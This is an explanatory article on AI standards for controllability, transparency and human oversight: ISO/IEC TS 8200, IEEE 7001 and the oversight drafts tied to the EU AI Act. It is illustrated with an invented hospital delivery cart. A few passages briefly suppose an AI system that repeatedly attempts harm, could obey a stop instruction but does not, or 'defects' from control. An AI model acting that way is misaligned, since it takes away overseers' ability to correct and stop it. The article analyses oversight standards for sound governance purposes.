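# AI standards on controllability, transparency and human oversight: ISO/IEC TS 8200, IEEE 7001 and their successors

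## What are these standards, and what do they mean by controllability, transparency and oversight?

A technical standard sets out agreed requirements or advice for a product, process or service, which organisations can choose to follow. Standards exist for screw threads, toy safety and quality management, and over the past decade standards bodies have also written them for artificial intelligence. A few of these deal with properties close to what researchers call alignment, which is roughly whether an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

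ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), concerns whether someone outside an AI system can take control of it. IEEE 7001, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, grades how much information a system or its designers give to five groups of people. Two drafts on human oversight, one international and one European, are following these published documents. Almost everyone agrees that AI should be controllable and transparent, partly because the words don't commit anyone to anything specific. The committees behind all four documents had to deal with this vagueness, because an assessor needs something more definite.

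### Who writes them

Private bodies write these standards. As Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) explain in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, a legal study of human oversight, such bodies adopt standards by consensus among interested parties, rather than by the democratic procedure a parliament uses to adopt laws. Unlike laws, standards bind nobody and usually aren't free to read.

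The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through technical committees in which their national member bodies take part. The two organisations share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles artificial intelligence. SC 42 prepared TS 8200 and is now preparing the international guidance on human oversight.

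IEEE is a professional association of engineers that develops standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* traces IEEE 7001 to an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that the association launched in 2016. The same initiative led to the 7000 series, which includes documents on data privacy, children's data and algorithmic bias. This work is slow. The association authorised the 7001 project in December 2016, approved the finished standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The roboticist Alan Winfield chaired the working group.

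In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, develop AI standards through their joint committee, JTC 21. Members must give a finished European Standard the status of a national standard without altering it, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a JTC 21 draft on logging.

### Kinds of document and kinds of text

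ISO/IEC TS 8200 is a Technical Specification, so its account of controllability is meant to be provisional. ISO publishes a Technical Specification when work is still under technical development, or when a committee cannot yet reach the agreement needed for a full International Standard. The document is available for immediate use, and ISO collects feedback on it and may later turn it into a standard. ISO also publishes Technical Reports, which only inform, and Guides, which give advice without setting requirements.

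The type of an ISO document reflects how settled the committee's agreement is, and readers have to check the text itself to see how demanding it is. ISO's full standards include guideline standards, and the oversight draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, is on its way to becoming one. TS 8200 has a lower status but contains a clause headed as requirements.

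IEEE 7001 sets requirements rather than offering guidelines, according to *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper its drafters published on the draft some months before the standard was approved. To call a system compliant, a designer must meet the requirements for at least one level of transparency for at least one of the five groups.

Within each document, normative text contains what a user must satisfy to claim conformity, while informative text explains or illustrates. The verbs usually show how strong a provision is: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Ho-Dac and Martinez use a version of this scale to judge how much a rule on human oversight demands, and it is useful for reading any of these documents. Under TS 8200, for example, those involved with an AI system "should" consider and practise controllability, which makes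 this a recommendation. The two annexes, which offer sample paperwork for recording verification and validation results, are informative, so a company can keep its records in some other form.

The terms "verification" and "validation" recur throughout the field. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose. Winfield and colleagues phrase these checks as the questions "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?"

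### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Companies can have strong reasons to follow a standard even when it is voluntary. The clearest case is the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that places duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, describes the Act as working through the EU's existing product safety system. In that system, the law states essential requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. A European standard with this role is called a harmonised standard. A company may take another route, but it must then show that it complies without the help of that presumption.

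The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that JTC 21 is preparing a set of such standards in response to the Commission's request. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, went out for public comment in August 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the page for the draft from the German standards institute DIN, gave 7 October as the closing date. The annex that maps the draft to the Act is informative, although the draft's legal interest comes from that connection.

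TS 8200 and IEEE 7001 are not harmonised standards, which have to be European standards that the Commission requested. They can influence European law only indirectly, when committees borrow their ideas or companies use them as evidence of good practice.

Ho-Dac and Martinez argue that whether a human must oversee a system, and how closely, is a political choice because people's fundamental rights depend on it. They think a standard may refine or strengthen the law's requirements but never weaken them. I think this division between legislatures and standards bodies is right in principle, but it assumes the law's requirements are clear, and the AI Act is less clear about human oversight than one would hope.

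### Which texts are free to read

Anyone can download IEEE 7001 for free through IEEE's GET programme. The programme has covered standards on AI ethics and governance since the launch described in IEEE SA's *IEEE Introduces New Program for Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance* (2023).

ISO/IEC sells the 34-page TS 8200 for 159 Swiss francs. A free preview contains the table of contents, the introduction and the definitions, but ends early in clause 5 of nine, before the clauses on the characteristics of control, the requirements, and the design and testing of controllable systems. The international draft on oversight costs at least 74.40 euros and the European one at least 105.20 euros. Ho-Dac and Martinez note that in March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice required access to the full text of harmonised standards for the first time. The ruling doesn't cover TS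 8200, which is not a harmonised standard.

### Controllability

TS 8200 defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent. TS 8200 explains in its introduction that it does not presuppose who or what is in charge, so a second computer program can be a controller.

A delivery robot with a red stop switch and a software function that accepts remote commands illustrates the remaining terms. The switch and the function are control points, the parts of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. If a remote operator takes over from the warehouse software, the handover of those control points is a transfer of control. The robot need not change what it is doing at that moment, because the operator can take over the controls without using them yet. If the operator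 then parks the robot at the kerb, it is in a safe state provided that being there neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. ISO/IEC counts every uncertain state as unsafe, so a robot whose condition nobody can determine is in an unsafe state even if it is standing harmlessly in a corner.

A system is controllable if it can represent its states to the controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. ISO/IEC takes its definition of control from software engineering. To control a system is to compare its output with the expected output and correct any mismatch, which assumes that somebody knows what output to expect. The expected output is usually easy to know for a robot on a pavement, but much harder for a system whose users consult it because they do not know the answer.

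ISO/IEC and IEEE define "autonomous" differently. ISO/IEC (2022), the terminology standard on which TS 8200 builds, reserves the word for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that only runs without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". Under IEEE 7001, a system is autonomous if it can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human involvement. A robot vacuum cleaner is therefore autonomous for IEEE but only automated for ISO. A reader who misses this difference will think the two documents disagree about far more than they do.

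### Transparency and explainability

The draft of IEEE 7001 defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of detail and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Winfield and colleagues stress the word "honest", which they use to exclude anything false or deceptive. A truthful description that has no bearing on the causes would not meet the definition, nor would a complete log given to a frightened patient who can't make sense of it.

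ISO and IEC define transparency less strictly than IEEE does. Their *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), a full International Standard that SC 42 prepared with JTC 21, defines a system as transparent when stakeholders receive relevant information about it, which can include its features, limitations, data or design choices. The taxonomy also covers labour practices and environmental effects. A company that publishes its model's carbon footprint therefore contributes to transparency in ISO's sense but not in IEEE's, because it hasn't explained why the model did anything.

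The IEEE drafters treat explainability as part of transparency, meaning the extent to which people without specialist training can access a system's internal state and understand how it reaches decisions. A data log that only an engineer can read can make a robot more transparent without making it more explainable. ISO and IEC don't draw this line. Their separate specification on explainability, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets explainability goals for developers, auditors and regulators as well as users. In both traditions, explainability provides less than the term seems to imply. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

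### Human oversight

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not define it. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineers' association, summarises Article 14 as requiring either the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to build in oversight measures or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry them out. Ho-Dac and Martinez regret the lack of a definition, though they allow that the notion may still be too immature to define. They collect three elements of oversight from across the Act: a person understands the system, monitors it, and can intervene. They would also require this person to have the skills, training and authority to do so.

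The scope of the international draft describes human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and doesn't mention understanding. Understanding matters because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than they should, which can leave a person monitoring a system and able to stop it without knowing when to do so. The European draft has a separate section for terms related to human oversight, according to the table of contents in DIN's listing. If the Commission cites the final version, a private committee may well have written the most authoritative definition of a legal duty.

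TS 8200 calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". Controllability is a property of the machine, while oversight is something people do. A supervisor cannot intervene in a system that accepts no instructions. But a controllable system is not under human oversight if nobody is at the controls or if its controller is another program. The international draft extends TS 8200 from the controllability of the machine to oversight by people.

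### What a system can do and what it tends to do

This section needs one more term, which comes from AI safety research rather than these documents. A garage can test a car's brakes by measuring how quickly it stops from 50 km/h, but no number of these tests would show whether the owner has a habit of speeding, following too closely or braking late.

A model's propensity is what it tends to do across situations, whereas its capability is what it is able to do. A car's stopping power is a capability, and its driver's habits are a propensity. A chatbot may be able to write a persuasive lie, but finding out how often it lies, to whom and under what pressure requires a separate investigation.

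TS 8200's definition of controllability concerns whether a controller can stop a system. A system that attempts something harmful every morning meets the definition if it stops each time its controller tells it to. If its designers also give an honest and intelligible account of what caused each attempt, they have provided transparency in IEEE's sense. Meeting both definitions does not prevent the system from making further attempts.

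## How does ISO/IEC TS 8200 make controllability testable?

Work on TS 8200 began in 2021 with a proposal in which ISO/IEC gave six reasons for writing it. The first is that nobody can fully explain how a deep neural network reaches its outputs, so a system built on one may behave in ways its makers did not foresee and endanger its users. The proposal relies on outside intervention and contains no plan for making such systems predictable. Its reasoning is that a system that acts on a wrong decision can do damage if nobody outside it is able to step in.

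To intervene, a human or another agent has to be able to transfer control to or from the system, and designers should consider where that transfer has to be possible. It should be easy to carry out, within reasonable limits of time, space and energy. Either side may be uncertain during the handover, and someone has to test whether the arrangement works.

This is a good, long-standing engineering practice. A factory can fit a cut-off switch to a press whose faults it cannot predict, and test the switch without understanding the faults. But "able to intervene" is still vague, and ISO/IEC asked its working group on trustworthiness to make it precise.

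The wording had softened by the time ISO/IEC published the specification in April 2024. The proposal said the effectiveness of control "needs to be tested", but the published introduction says it "can be tested". The proposal also said designers "should" consider the points of transfer, which became "can" in the published text. Some of these changes may be editorial, because ISO keeps requirements out of introductions, and the milder verbs were already in ISO/IEC's draft of late 2023. The clauses after the introduction contain the method itself.

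### Two conditions and a separate control part

Each of the two conditions for controllability suggests a test. The first condition is that the system shows its states to a controller, so a tester compares the state the system reports with its actual state. The second is that the system carries out instructions, so the tester issues one and checks that the state changes, since a message confirming that the instruction arrived would not be enough.

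ISO/IEC lists three ways for a controller to observe a system. The controller can call a function that returns the system's current values, receive signals the system sends, or watch what the system physically does. Being able to watch physical behavior makes the first condition much easier to meet for a machine that moves around a building than for a program that scores loan applications. ISO/IEC leaves the choice of method to the designer.

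ISO/IEC sets aside several meanings that "control" has in neighbouring standards. In its guidance on AI risk management, control means an organisation's ability to restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. In its quality model for AI, "user controllability" is part of usability and concerns the interface. TS 8200 is mainly about the functions behind the interface, so a hospital rule telling staff to stop a malfunctioning machine is not controllability in this sense, and neither is a stop icon that isn't connected to anything.

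Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, an AI system does not control itself. A controllable AI system is a "system of systems" with two components, one that realises the AI and one that realises controllability, and the second counts as an external agent. In a mobile robot, for instance, the navigation software might belong to the first component and the circuit between the stop button and the brake to the second. A tester can examine that circuit alone, or with the navigation software deliberately broken, and establish that the button cuts the power to a motor without having to predict what a neural network will do.

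Two other passages in ISO/IEC TS 8200 make the separation less firm. The first allows designers to implement control through the system's ordinary functions as well as through facilities built for that purpose. For example, staff could clear a corridor by sending a robot on a delivery elsewhere, but this would work only as long as the navigation software did. The second allows an external agent to implement its control logic with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards. The controlling part could then be as hard to predict as the part it controls, which would bring back the problem the proposal started from.

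Clause 5, which sets out the concept of controllability, does not require the two parts to be independent. An assessor should therefore trace each instruction from the control point to whatever carries it out, and note whether the AI has to be working properly for the instruction to take effect.

### Turning behaviour into states

An invented example makes the rest of the scheme easier to follow. A hospital has a delivery cart that carries medicines and samples between wards at 1.2 metres per second. Its designers give it four states:

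- **docked**, when it is charging in its bay
- **travelling**, when it is driving itself
- **stopped**, when it is standing somewhere on its route with the brake on
- **manual**, when the motor is disconnected and a person is pushing it

The cart has three control points: a red stop button on its side, a function on the ward's tablet that can pause a journey, resume it or send the cart back to its bay, and a lever that disconnects the motor and releases the brake. Normally, the hospital's dispatch software is the controller.

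The cart's speed, position, battery charge and wheel angle vary continuously, so a tester could never try every combination. ISO/IEC TS 8200 therefore describes states as a mapping from a continuous space of parameters to a discrete set. Any number of slightly different speeds and positions all count as "travelling", and the tester only has to check four states and the transitions between them. Computer scientists call this kind of model a finite state machine, a term TS 8200 also defines.

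A bad list of states would make the tests meaningless, so ISO/IEC makes four recommendations for choosing states. Each state should be meaningful in the business logic. It matters to a hospital whether a cart is travelling, but not whether its left wheel is turning slightly faster than its right. A state should also last long enough for someone to run tests and carry out operations on it. A fifth of a second between travelling and braking would be a poor candidate because a tester couldn't do anything in that time.

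The third recommendation is that qualified stakeholders should be able to observe each state by technical means, such as logs, debugging tools or breakpoints that pause a program. This is fairly easy to meet, since an engineer reading yesterday's log would satisfy it. A nurse needs to know the cart's state now, so the first condition of controllability matters more to her than this recommendation. The fourth is that a defined set of operations should lead into each state, so that a tester can put the cart into "manual" by pulling the lever rather than waiting for it to end up there.

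A state also has a degree of stability, which is how far its parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a period. The business can set a tolerance. If the hospital accepts a variation of 0.1 metres per second, a cart moving at 1.15 metres per second is still in a stable travelling state. ISO/IEC considers stability most important where a person has to exercise the control, presumably because people need time to read a display before acting on it.

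The weak point of this approach is that the list of states may be incomplete. ISO/IEC TS 8200 says designers can check whether their list is complete, but concedes that with deep learning some states may always remain unidentified, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance. Suppose the cart's cameras register a glass door as open space. The cart pushes against the door with its wheels slipping while the tablet shows "travelling". None of the four states describes this, so a tester who worked through every transition on the list would not find it.

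That limitation is serious, and it is harder to accept in language models. It is tolerable for the cart as long as one control point works in every state. The stop button cuts power to the motor, so it also works at the glass door.

### Safe, unsafe and out of control

ISO/IEC TS 8200 classifies states as safe or unsafe, and separately by whether the system operates as specified. These classifications don't always match. A cart with a flat battery in an empty storeroom has failed to operate as specified but is probably safe. If the designers didn't account for patients on crutches, a cart that follows its route at the right speed towards one is operating as specified but is unsafe.

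Distinguishing failures from unsafe states is useful because a company can easily mistake a low failure rate for evidence of safety. ISO/IEC's example is less convincing. An AI system in a financial service wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay a loan and blocks it, which ISO/IEC describes as a failure that does not mean the system has entered an unsafe state. But by definition a safe state must not lead to unwanted consequences, and the applicant presumably wanted the loan. The example works if "unwanted" means unwanted by the lender, or if safety covers only some kinds of harm. The definition doesn't specify either, so a tester needs a list of which consequences count and for whom.

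Taken literally, the definition is also very demanding, because almost anything a moving cart does can lead to an unwanted consequence. It would help to divide "travelling" into one state for a clear path and another for an obstructed one, but the cart would then need sensors that can tell them apart. The "stopped" state is not always safe either. A cart that obeys a stop command can create a new hazard by halting in front of a fire door, so a test of the stop button should record where the cart stops as well as whether it does.

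ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines an out of control state as an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. It lists interrupted communication, limited resources, security problems and "system defection" as possible causes, but does not explain the last. The word "feasible" excludes unreasonable demands. A cart moving at 1.2 metres per second cannot stop within a centimetre, so it is not out of control if it fails to do so. The word "cannot" leaves it unclear whether a system is out of control when it can carry out an instruction but does not. This ambiguity matters far more for advanced models than for carts.

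Even for a cart, the definition of "out of control" needs to specify a control point. If the cart loses its wireless connection in a lift, the nurse with the tablet can no longer pause it, but a porter standing beside it can still press the red button. A test report that gives a single answer for the whole machine omits this difference.

### Moving from one state to another

Once designers have listed the states, they can say which ones a transition should end in. ISO/IEC TS 8200 calls these the target, a finite set of states that stakeholders find acceptable. It recommends that designers identify the target during design and development, and that the transitions into it be verified and validated during testing.

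The controller may start a transition, as when the nurse pauses a journey. The system may also change state by itself when some condition holds, as when the cart goes to its bay because its battery is low. An outside event, such as a collision that trips the bumper, may also force a transition.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes sufficient conditions, which bring about a transition by themselves, from necessary ones, which must hold but do not bring it about. For example, pressing the red button should be sufficient to stop the cart, and a free charging bay is necessary for it to dock. The two kinds of condition need different tests. If the cart fails to stop after even one press, pressing the button is not sufficient. To test the necessary condition, the tester blocks the bay and checks that the cart never reports that it has docked.

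A transition has up to two parts. During launching, the system performs internal operations such as calling functions or allocating memory, which may happen too quickly to record. Adaptation follows if the surroundings react and the system has to adjust. ISO/IEC's example is a vehicle that accelerates, meets more air resistance and adjusts its stability controls until it reaches the new speed. When the fully loaded cart brakes on a freshly mopped floor, launching might take a few milliseconds, while adaptation lasts until the wheels stop turning. A tester who stops timing when the log shows "brake command received" leaves adaptation out of the measurement.

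If a transition fails, ISO/IEC suggests that a reset or some other configured operation can return the system to its original state, where it can stay or try again. This is sensible when a program fails to save a file, but it's a bad rule for a cart that fails to stop, because the cart's original state was "travelling". For any transition meant to prevent harm, the designers would do better to specify a separate fallback, such as cutting power to the motor, and the tester should make the first attempt fail on purpose to see whether the fallback works.

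Some side effects remain even after the system returns to its earlier state. If sudden braking throws a blood sample off the shelf, resuming the journey does not put it back. ISO/IEC asks for careful consideration of irreversible side effects in domains such as material processing and manufacturing, and the same care seems warranted in hospitals.

### Taking over the controls

The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. The span for halting the cart consists of the red button and the tablet's pause function, while the span for pushing it out of the way is just the lever. ISO/IEC counts control as effective only if the controller uses the correct span, the side effects are acceptable and the control works as intended. Someone who pulls the lever to stop the cart on a ramp has used the wrong span, and the cart will roll downhill even though all its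 parts work.

A transfer of control consists of disengagement, in which the old controller releases a set of control points, and engagement, in which the new controller takes them over. Engagement can include a confirmation that the transfer has happened. If the dispatch software releases control too early when the nurse takes over, nobody controls the cart for a while. If it releases control too late, the nurse may send a command to pause just as the software sends one to resume.

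ISO/IEC also defines two terms that programmers know from databases. An atomic operation is guaranteed to happen completely or not at all. A transaction is a set of related operations that has the same guarantee and also keeps the data consistent, isolated from other operations and durable. Banks use transactions so that money cannot leave one account without arriving in another. The handover of control points would be an obvious use for transactions, although it is unclear from the definitions where ISO/IEC applies them.

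Uncertainty can arise on both sides of a handover, and ISO/IEC wants designers to remove it, minimise it or at least mitigate it. The cart's status on the tablet may be out of date. After five seconds without an update, a moving cart is six metres further on than the map shows. The nurse may not know whether her tap registered or whether a colleague at the other end of the ward has also taken over. A confirmation that names the current controller would resolve most of the nurse's uncertainty, but it would not fix the outdated cart status.

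The table of contents of ISO/IEC TS 8200 lists a separate heading in clause 6 for each of these subjects and another for "collaborative control". Judging by the heading alone, that section seems to cover systems with several controllers at once. If so, it would be relevant to the nurse and the dispatch software.

### What taking control costs

ISO/IEC defines the cost of control as the resources a controller uses for control, together with the external effects of that control. Resources include time, space, energy, material and anything else that runs out, and external effects include side effects and changes to the environment. Including cost is meant to prevent a system that takes an hour to respond from passing a test merely because a controller can take over. TS 8200 treats the cost of transferring control under a separate heading.

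The cart shows why the two costs need separate measurements. Suppose it meets an obstruction it cannot classify and sounds an alarm, but keeps moving. The nurse needs 2 seconds to notice, 3 to unlock the tablet and 3 more to read the message and confirm that she is taking over. Taking over does not slow the cart, so it drives on throughout:

8 s × 1.2 m/s = 9.6 m

She presses pause only then. If the brake slows the cart by 0.8 metres per second every second, the cart needs another 1.5 seconds and 0.9 metres to stop, which brings the total to 10.5 metres. A manufacturer that advertised a stopping distance of 0.9 metres would be reporting the cost of control accurately but leaving out the 9.6 metres the cart travels before it starts to brake.

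Halving the cart's speed would save 4.8 metres on the handover alone, while a perfect brake would save only 0.9 metres. If the hospital wanted the cart to stop within 3 metres of the alarm, the nurse would have 1.75 seconds to take over, which is unrealistic for someone looking after patients. The designers could make the cart stop by itself whenever it sounds the alarm, so that her 8 seconds would add no distance, but they would have to accept more false stops and later deliveries.

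The introduction to ISO/IEC TS 8200 refers to "reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits", but neither the definitions nor clause 5 gives figures for them. What is reasonable depends on the machine and the place, so a single limit for carts, credit scoring and power stations would make no sense. Without a set limit, however, designers choose the one that a tester will later apply, and they have an interest in choosing one the product can meet.

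### The clauses on requirements, levels and testing

The longest free sample of ISO/IEC TS 8200 stops at the start of clause 6. The headings and page numbers for the rest of the document show how it is organised, but not how strict it is.

Clause 7.2 is titled "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", although the introduction describes the whole document as "primarily intended as a guidance", which leaves room for some requirements. A buyer who writes "must comply with TS 8200" into a contract needs to know whether the sentences in that clause use "shall". Clause 5 never uses the word. Its provisions on states and transitions are recommendations or statements of what is possible, and a company could ignore several of them and still conform.

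ISO/IEC's table of contents places the requirements on pages 20 and 21, so there cannot be many. They come in two parts, one general and one for continuous learning systems, which go on learning after they enter service. Those systems need separate treatment because their behaviour can change after testing. If the hospital's cart learns to take corners faster, last month's measurements no longer describe how it moves. A rule requiring repeat tests after a change would make sense, but the heading does not show whether ISO/IEC wrote one.

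Clause 7.3, on controllability levels, starts on page 21, and clause 8 starts on page 22. The headings don't show how many levels there are or how they differ. Readers from the car industry may confuse these levels with a scale they already know for something also called controllability.

That scale comes from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Controllability there means the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the driver" (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). The standard uses it, together with the severity of a hazard and people's exposure to it, to estimate risk. Controllability has four classes, from C0 to C3, with higher numbers for situations that are harder to control.

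The controllability class in ISO 26262 partly measures how the person reacts. TS 8200 treats controllability as a property of the machine and counts the nurse's 8 seconds only as time used to exercise control. A cart with an excellent stop button and no one nearby to press it could therefore do well under TS 8200 and terribly under ISO 26262. Shinde and colleagues point out that the car industry's definition presupposes an attentive driver, so it cannot apply directly to vehicles at the two highest levels of automation. They want to extend it to cover a vehicle's own fallback capability and how predictable its behaviour is to others. TS 8200 avoids this problem by allowing any external agent to be the controller, but as a result it is less informative about whether a real person would react in time. The international draft on human oversight addresses that gap.

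Clause 8 covers a system's inception, design and development. The design part has headings for architecture, risk management, safety-critical systems and training data. The training data heading suggests that ISO/IEC expects at least some controllability to depend on what the AI has learned, since training data would hardly matter if the control part were always a separate circuit. This fits the permission to use ordinary functions for control.

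Clause 9 (pages 26 to 29) deals directly with testing and puts both functional and non-functional testing under verification. In software engineering, functional tests check whether a feature does what it should, and non-functional tests check how well it does it, for instance how fast or how reliably under heavy use. Validation has its own headings, including one for "retrospective validation". Drug manufacturers use that term for validating a process from the records of a product already on the market, and the meaning here is probably similar. Two annexes give sample reports, one for verification and one for validation, each about two pages long.

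### What a tester would record for the cart

A tester could write a fair part of the hospital cart's verification report using only the public text. Each entry needs a starting state, a control point, an instruction, the resulting state, and the time and resources needed to reach it. The cart and the results below are invented, and the limits are ones its designers might have set.

| Test | Result | Designers' limit | Outcome |
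|---|---|---|---|
| Press the red button while the cart is travelling with a full load | Stopped after 0.9 m | 1.0 m | Pass |
| Pause the cart from the tablet, with a network delay of 0.4 s | Stopped after 1.4 m | 1.5 m | Pass |
| Sound the alarm and have a nurse take over | 8 s and 9.6 m before she has control | 3 m | Fail |
| Switch off the wireless network while the cart is travelling | Cart stops by itself after 3.3 m | 4 m | Pass |
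| Compare the state on the tablet with the real one, 20 times | Tablet wrong once, after someone pulled the lever | No errors | Fail |

Checking whether the button stops the cart is a functional test, and measuring the distances is non-functional. The test in the last row covers the first condition of controllability, while the others mainly cover the second. The tester would also record the software version, the load, the floor surface and where the cart came to rest, since a change in any of them could alter the result.

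The third row needs more than one trial. Eight seconds might be the average for twenty nurses on a quiet afternoon. If the slowest took 14 seconds because she was drawing up an injection when the alarm went off, the cart travelled 16.8 metres before she had control. A report with only the average would omit her response time, which the hospital has most reason to worry about. Nurses who know they are being tested will also react faster than they would during a night shift.

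The limits in the table matter as much as the results. If the designers had allowed 10 metres for the handover instead of 3, the same nurse with the same cart would have passed. Verification would not show that this limit was too loose, because it only compares the cart with its specification. Checking whether 10 metres is acceptable on a ward where patients are learning to walk again is part of validation, and the tester has to talk to the people who work there to find out.

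## How does IEEE 7001 turn transparency into levels?

A tester can measure the hospital cart's stopping distance in metres and the nurse's response time in seconds, but transparency has no unit. Winfield and colleagues concede that testing transparency seems impossible at first because, unlike energy consumption, it isn't a single physical property of a system.

The working group based the levels on what particular people can find out. An accident investigator may be unable to discover any of the causes of a crash, or may be able to reconstruct a detailed timeline, with recognisable stages in between. A user's understanding also varies, depending heavily on what documentation the maker provides and in what form. The group turned stages like these into thresholds and wrote a requirement for each.

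IEEE 7001 has a separate scale for each of five groups of people. Level 0 means no transparency, and level 5 means the most a system can achieve. Each level from 1 to 5 sets a qualitative requirement, such as a function that explains the robot's last action. The assessor applies a presence test, a yes-or-no check that the system demonstrably has the required feature, document or process. The number of levels was a compromise, because a finer scale would have made neighbouring levels harder to tell apart.

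IEEE 7001 covers driverless vehicles, care robots, and software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems, as well as the data developers use to train them. It sets out what designers have to achieve and how they would demonstrate it, but doesn't advise them on how to make a system transparent, so two manufacturers can meet the same level with quite different technology.

### Five groups of people

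The groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In the hospital example, the nurse is a user and needs to know why the cart has stopped outside the wrong ward. A visitor in the corridor is a bystander and may only want to know whether the cart's cameras are recording her. A certifier needs to see how the manufacturer tested the cart. If the cart runs over somebody's foot, an investigator needs a record of what happened, and a lawyer may later want evidence that the manufacturer took reasonable care.

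People can move between stakeholder groups. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a more detailed scoresheet for explanations, modelled on IEEE's, but does not sort its questions by stakeholder. It cites an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people adopted the viewpoints of different roles at different times. A ward manager, for example, might use the cart in the morning and look into its collision with a drip stand in the afternoon. The overlap does little harm in her case because she can consult the material for both groups.

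The breadth of the user group is more of a problem. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a European Commission review, covered the standard's near-final draft of October 2021. It found that the draft distinguishes lay users from domain experts and from the technicians who diagnose faults and maintain the system. Readers cannot tell from "level 2 for users" alone which of these people the manufacturer had in mind.

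None of the five groups includes machines, and IEEE 7001 leaves the transparency of one system to another out of scope. TS 8200, however, allows a computer program to be the controller. IEEE 7001 therefore has no scale for the dispatch software that controls the hospital cart for most of the day. A cart could score well on the scales for all five groups and still report the wrong position to that software.

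### The levels for users

The robot levels below come from the paper by Winfield and colleagues, which abbreviates the draft's definitions and covers only robots. The paper also gives its authors' views rather than IEEE's, so anyone assessing a system should use the wording of the published standard. Winikoff and colleagues summarise the user levels for systems in general.

| Level | Robots, from Winfield and colleagues | All systems, from Winikoff and colleagues |
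|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No transparency |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot will behave in different circumstances | General information on how the system works, including any relevant data |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's previous action, in text or speech, when a user asks for it | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
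| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The two versions agree closely below level 5, which the working group seems to have defined after the 2021 paper. The lower levels may be more demanding than the abbreviated table suggests. According to Soler Garrido and colleagues, the material for expert users at the first two levels must let them rehearse interactions with the system and must cover safe operation and supervision.

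At level 3, a care robot can explain why it did something the user has just seen, such as leaving the room. At level 4, it can also answer questions like "what would you do if I fell down?", so the user can find out what to expect before she falls. Winfield and colleagues hope that such answers will help users build a mental model of the robot.

The user scale is not cumulative, so a system can meet a higher level without meeting the ones below it. A designer may supply the interactive simulation of level 2 instead of the manual of level 1, or supply both. An assessor therefore has to list every level the system meets. Taken literally, the table would allow a level 4 rating for a robot with only a "what would you do if...?" function, even if it had no manual and could not explain anything it had done.

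### The levels for accident investigators

The investigators' scale, again in the abbreviated version for robots, is cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also provide everything that levels 1 to 3 require.

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for later playback |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and the outputs to motors and other moving parts |
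| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Suppose the hospital cart turns into a side corridor and hits a visitor. At level 1, the investigator can watch the collision. At level 2, she can see that the distance sensor detected an obstacle 1.5 metres ahead and that the motor kept running for another second. At level 3, the log also records the cart's decision to leave its usual route, and at level 4 it records the reason, perhaps a bed blocking the main corridor. Level 5 tools show all this on a floor plan, so she doesn't have to search through thousands of lines of data.

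The standard was partly meant to help explain why something happened, as well as what happened. IEEE SA describes driverless cars whose simple data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. On this scale, only level 4 includes reasons. Recording them requires access to the control system's internal processes, which an outside company's data logger would not normally have.

Level 3 can be met only if a suitable logging standard already exists. Winfield and colleagues note that in 2021 there was none for robots in general, although the car industry had one for its event data recorders. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, mention a later draft specification for an "ethical black box", a data logger for social robots. By "social robots" they mean robots that work with or close to people,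 which would include a hospital cart. An assessor would still have to decide whether a draft counts as an existing standard.

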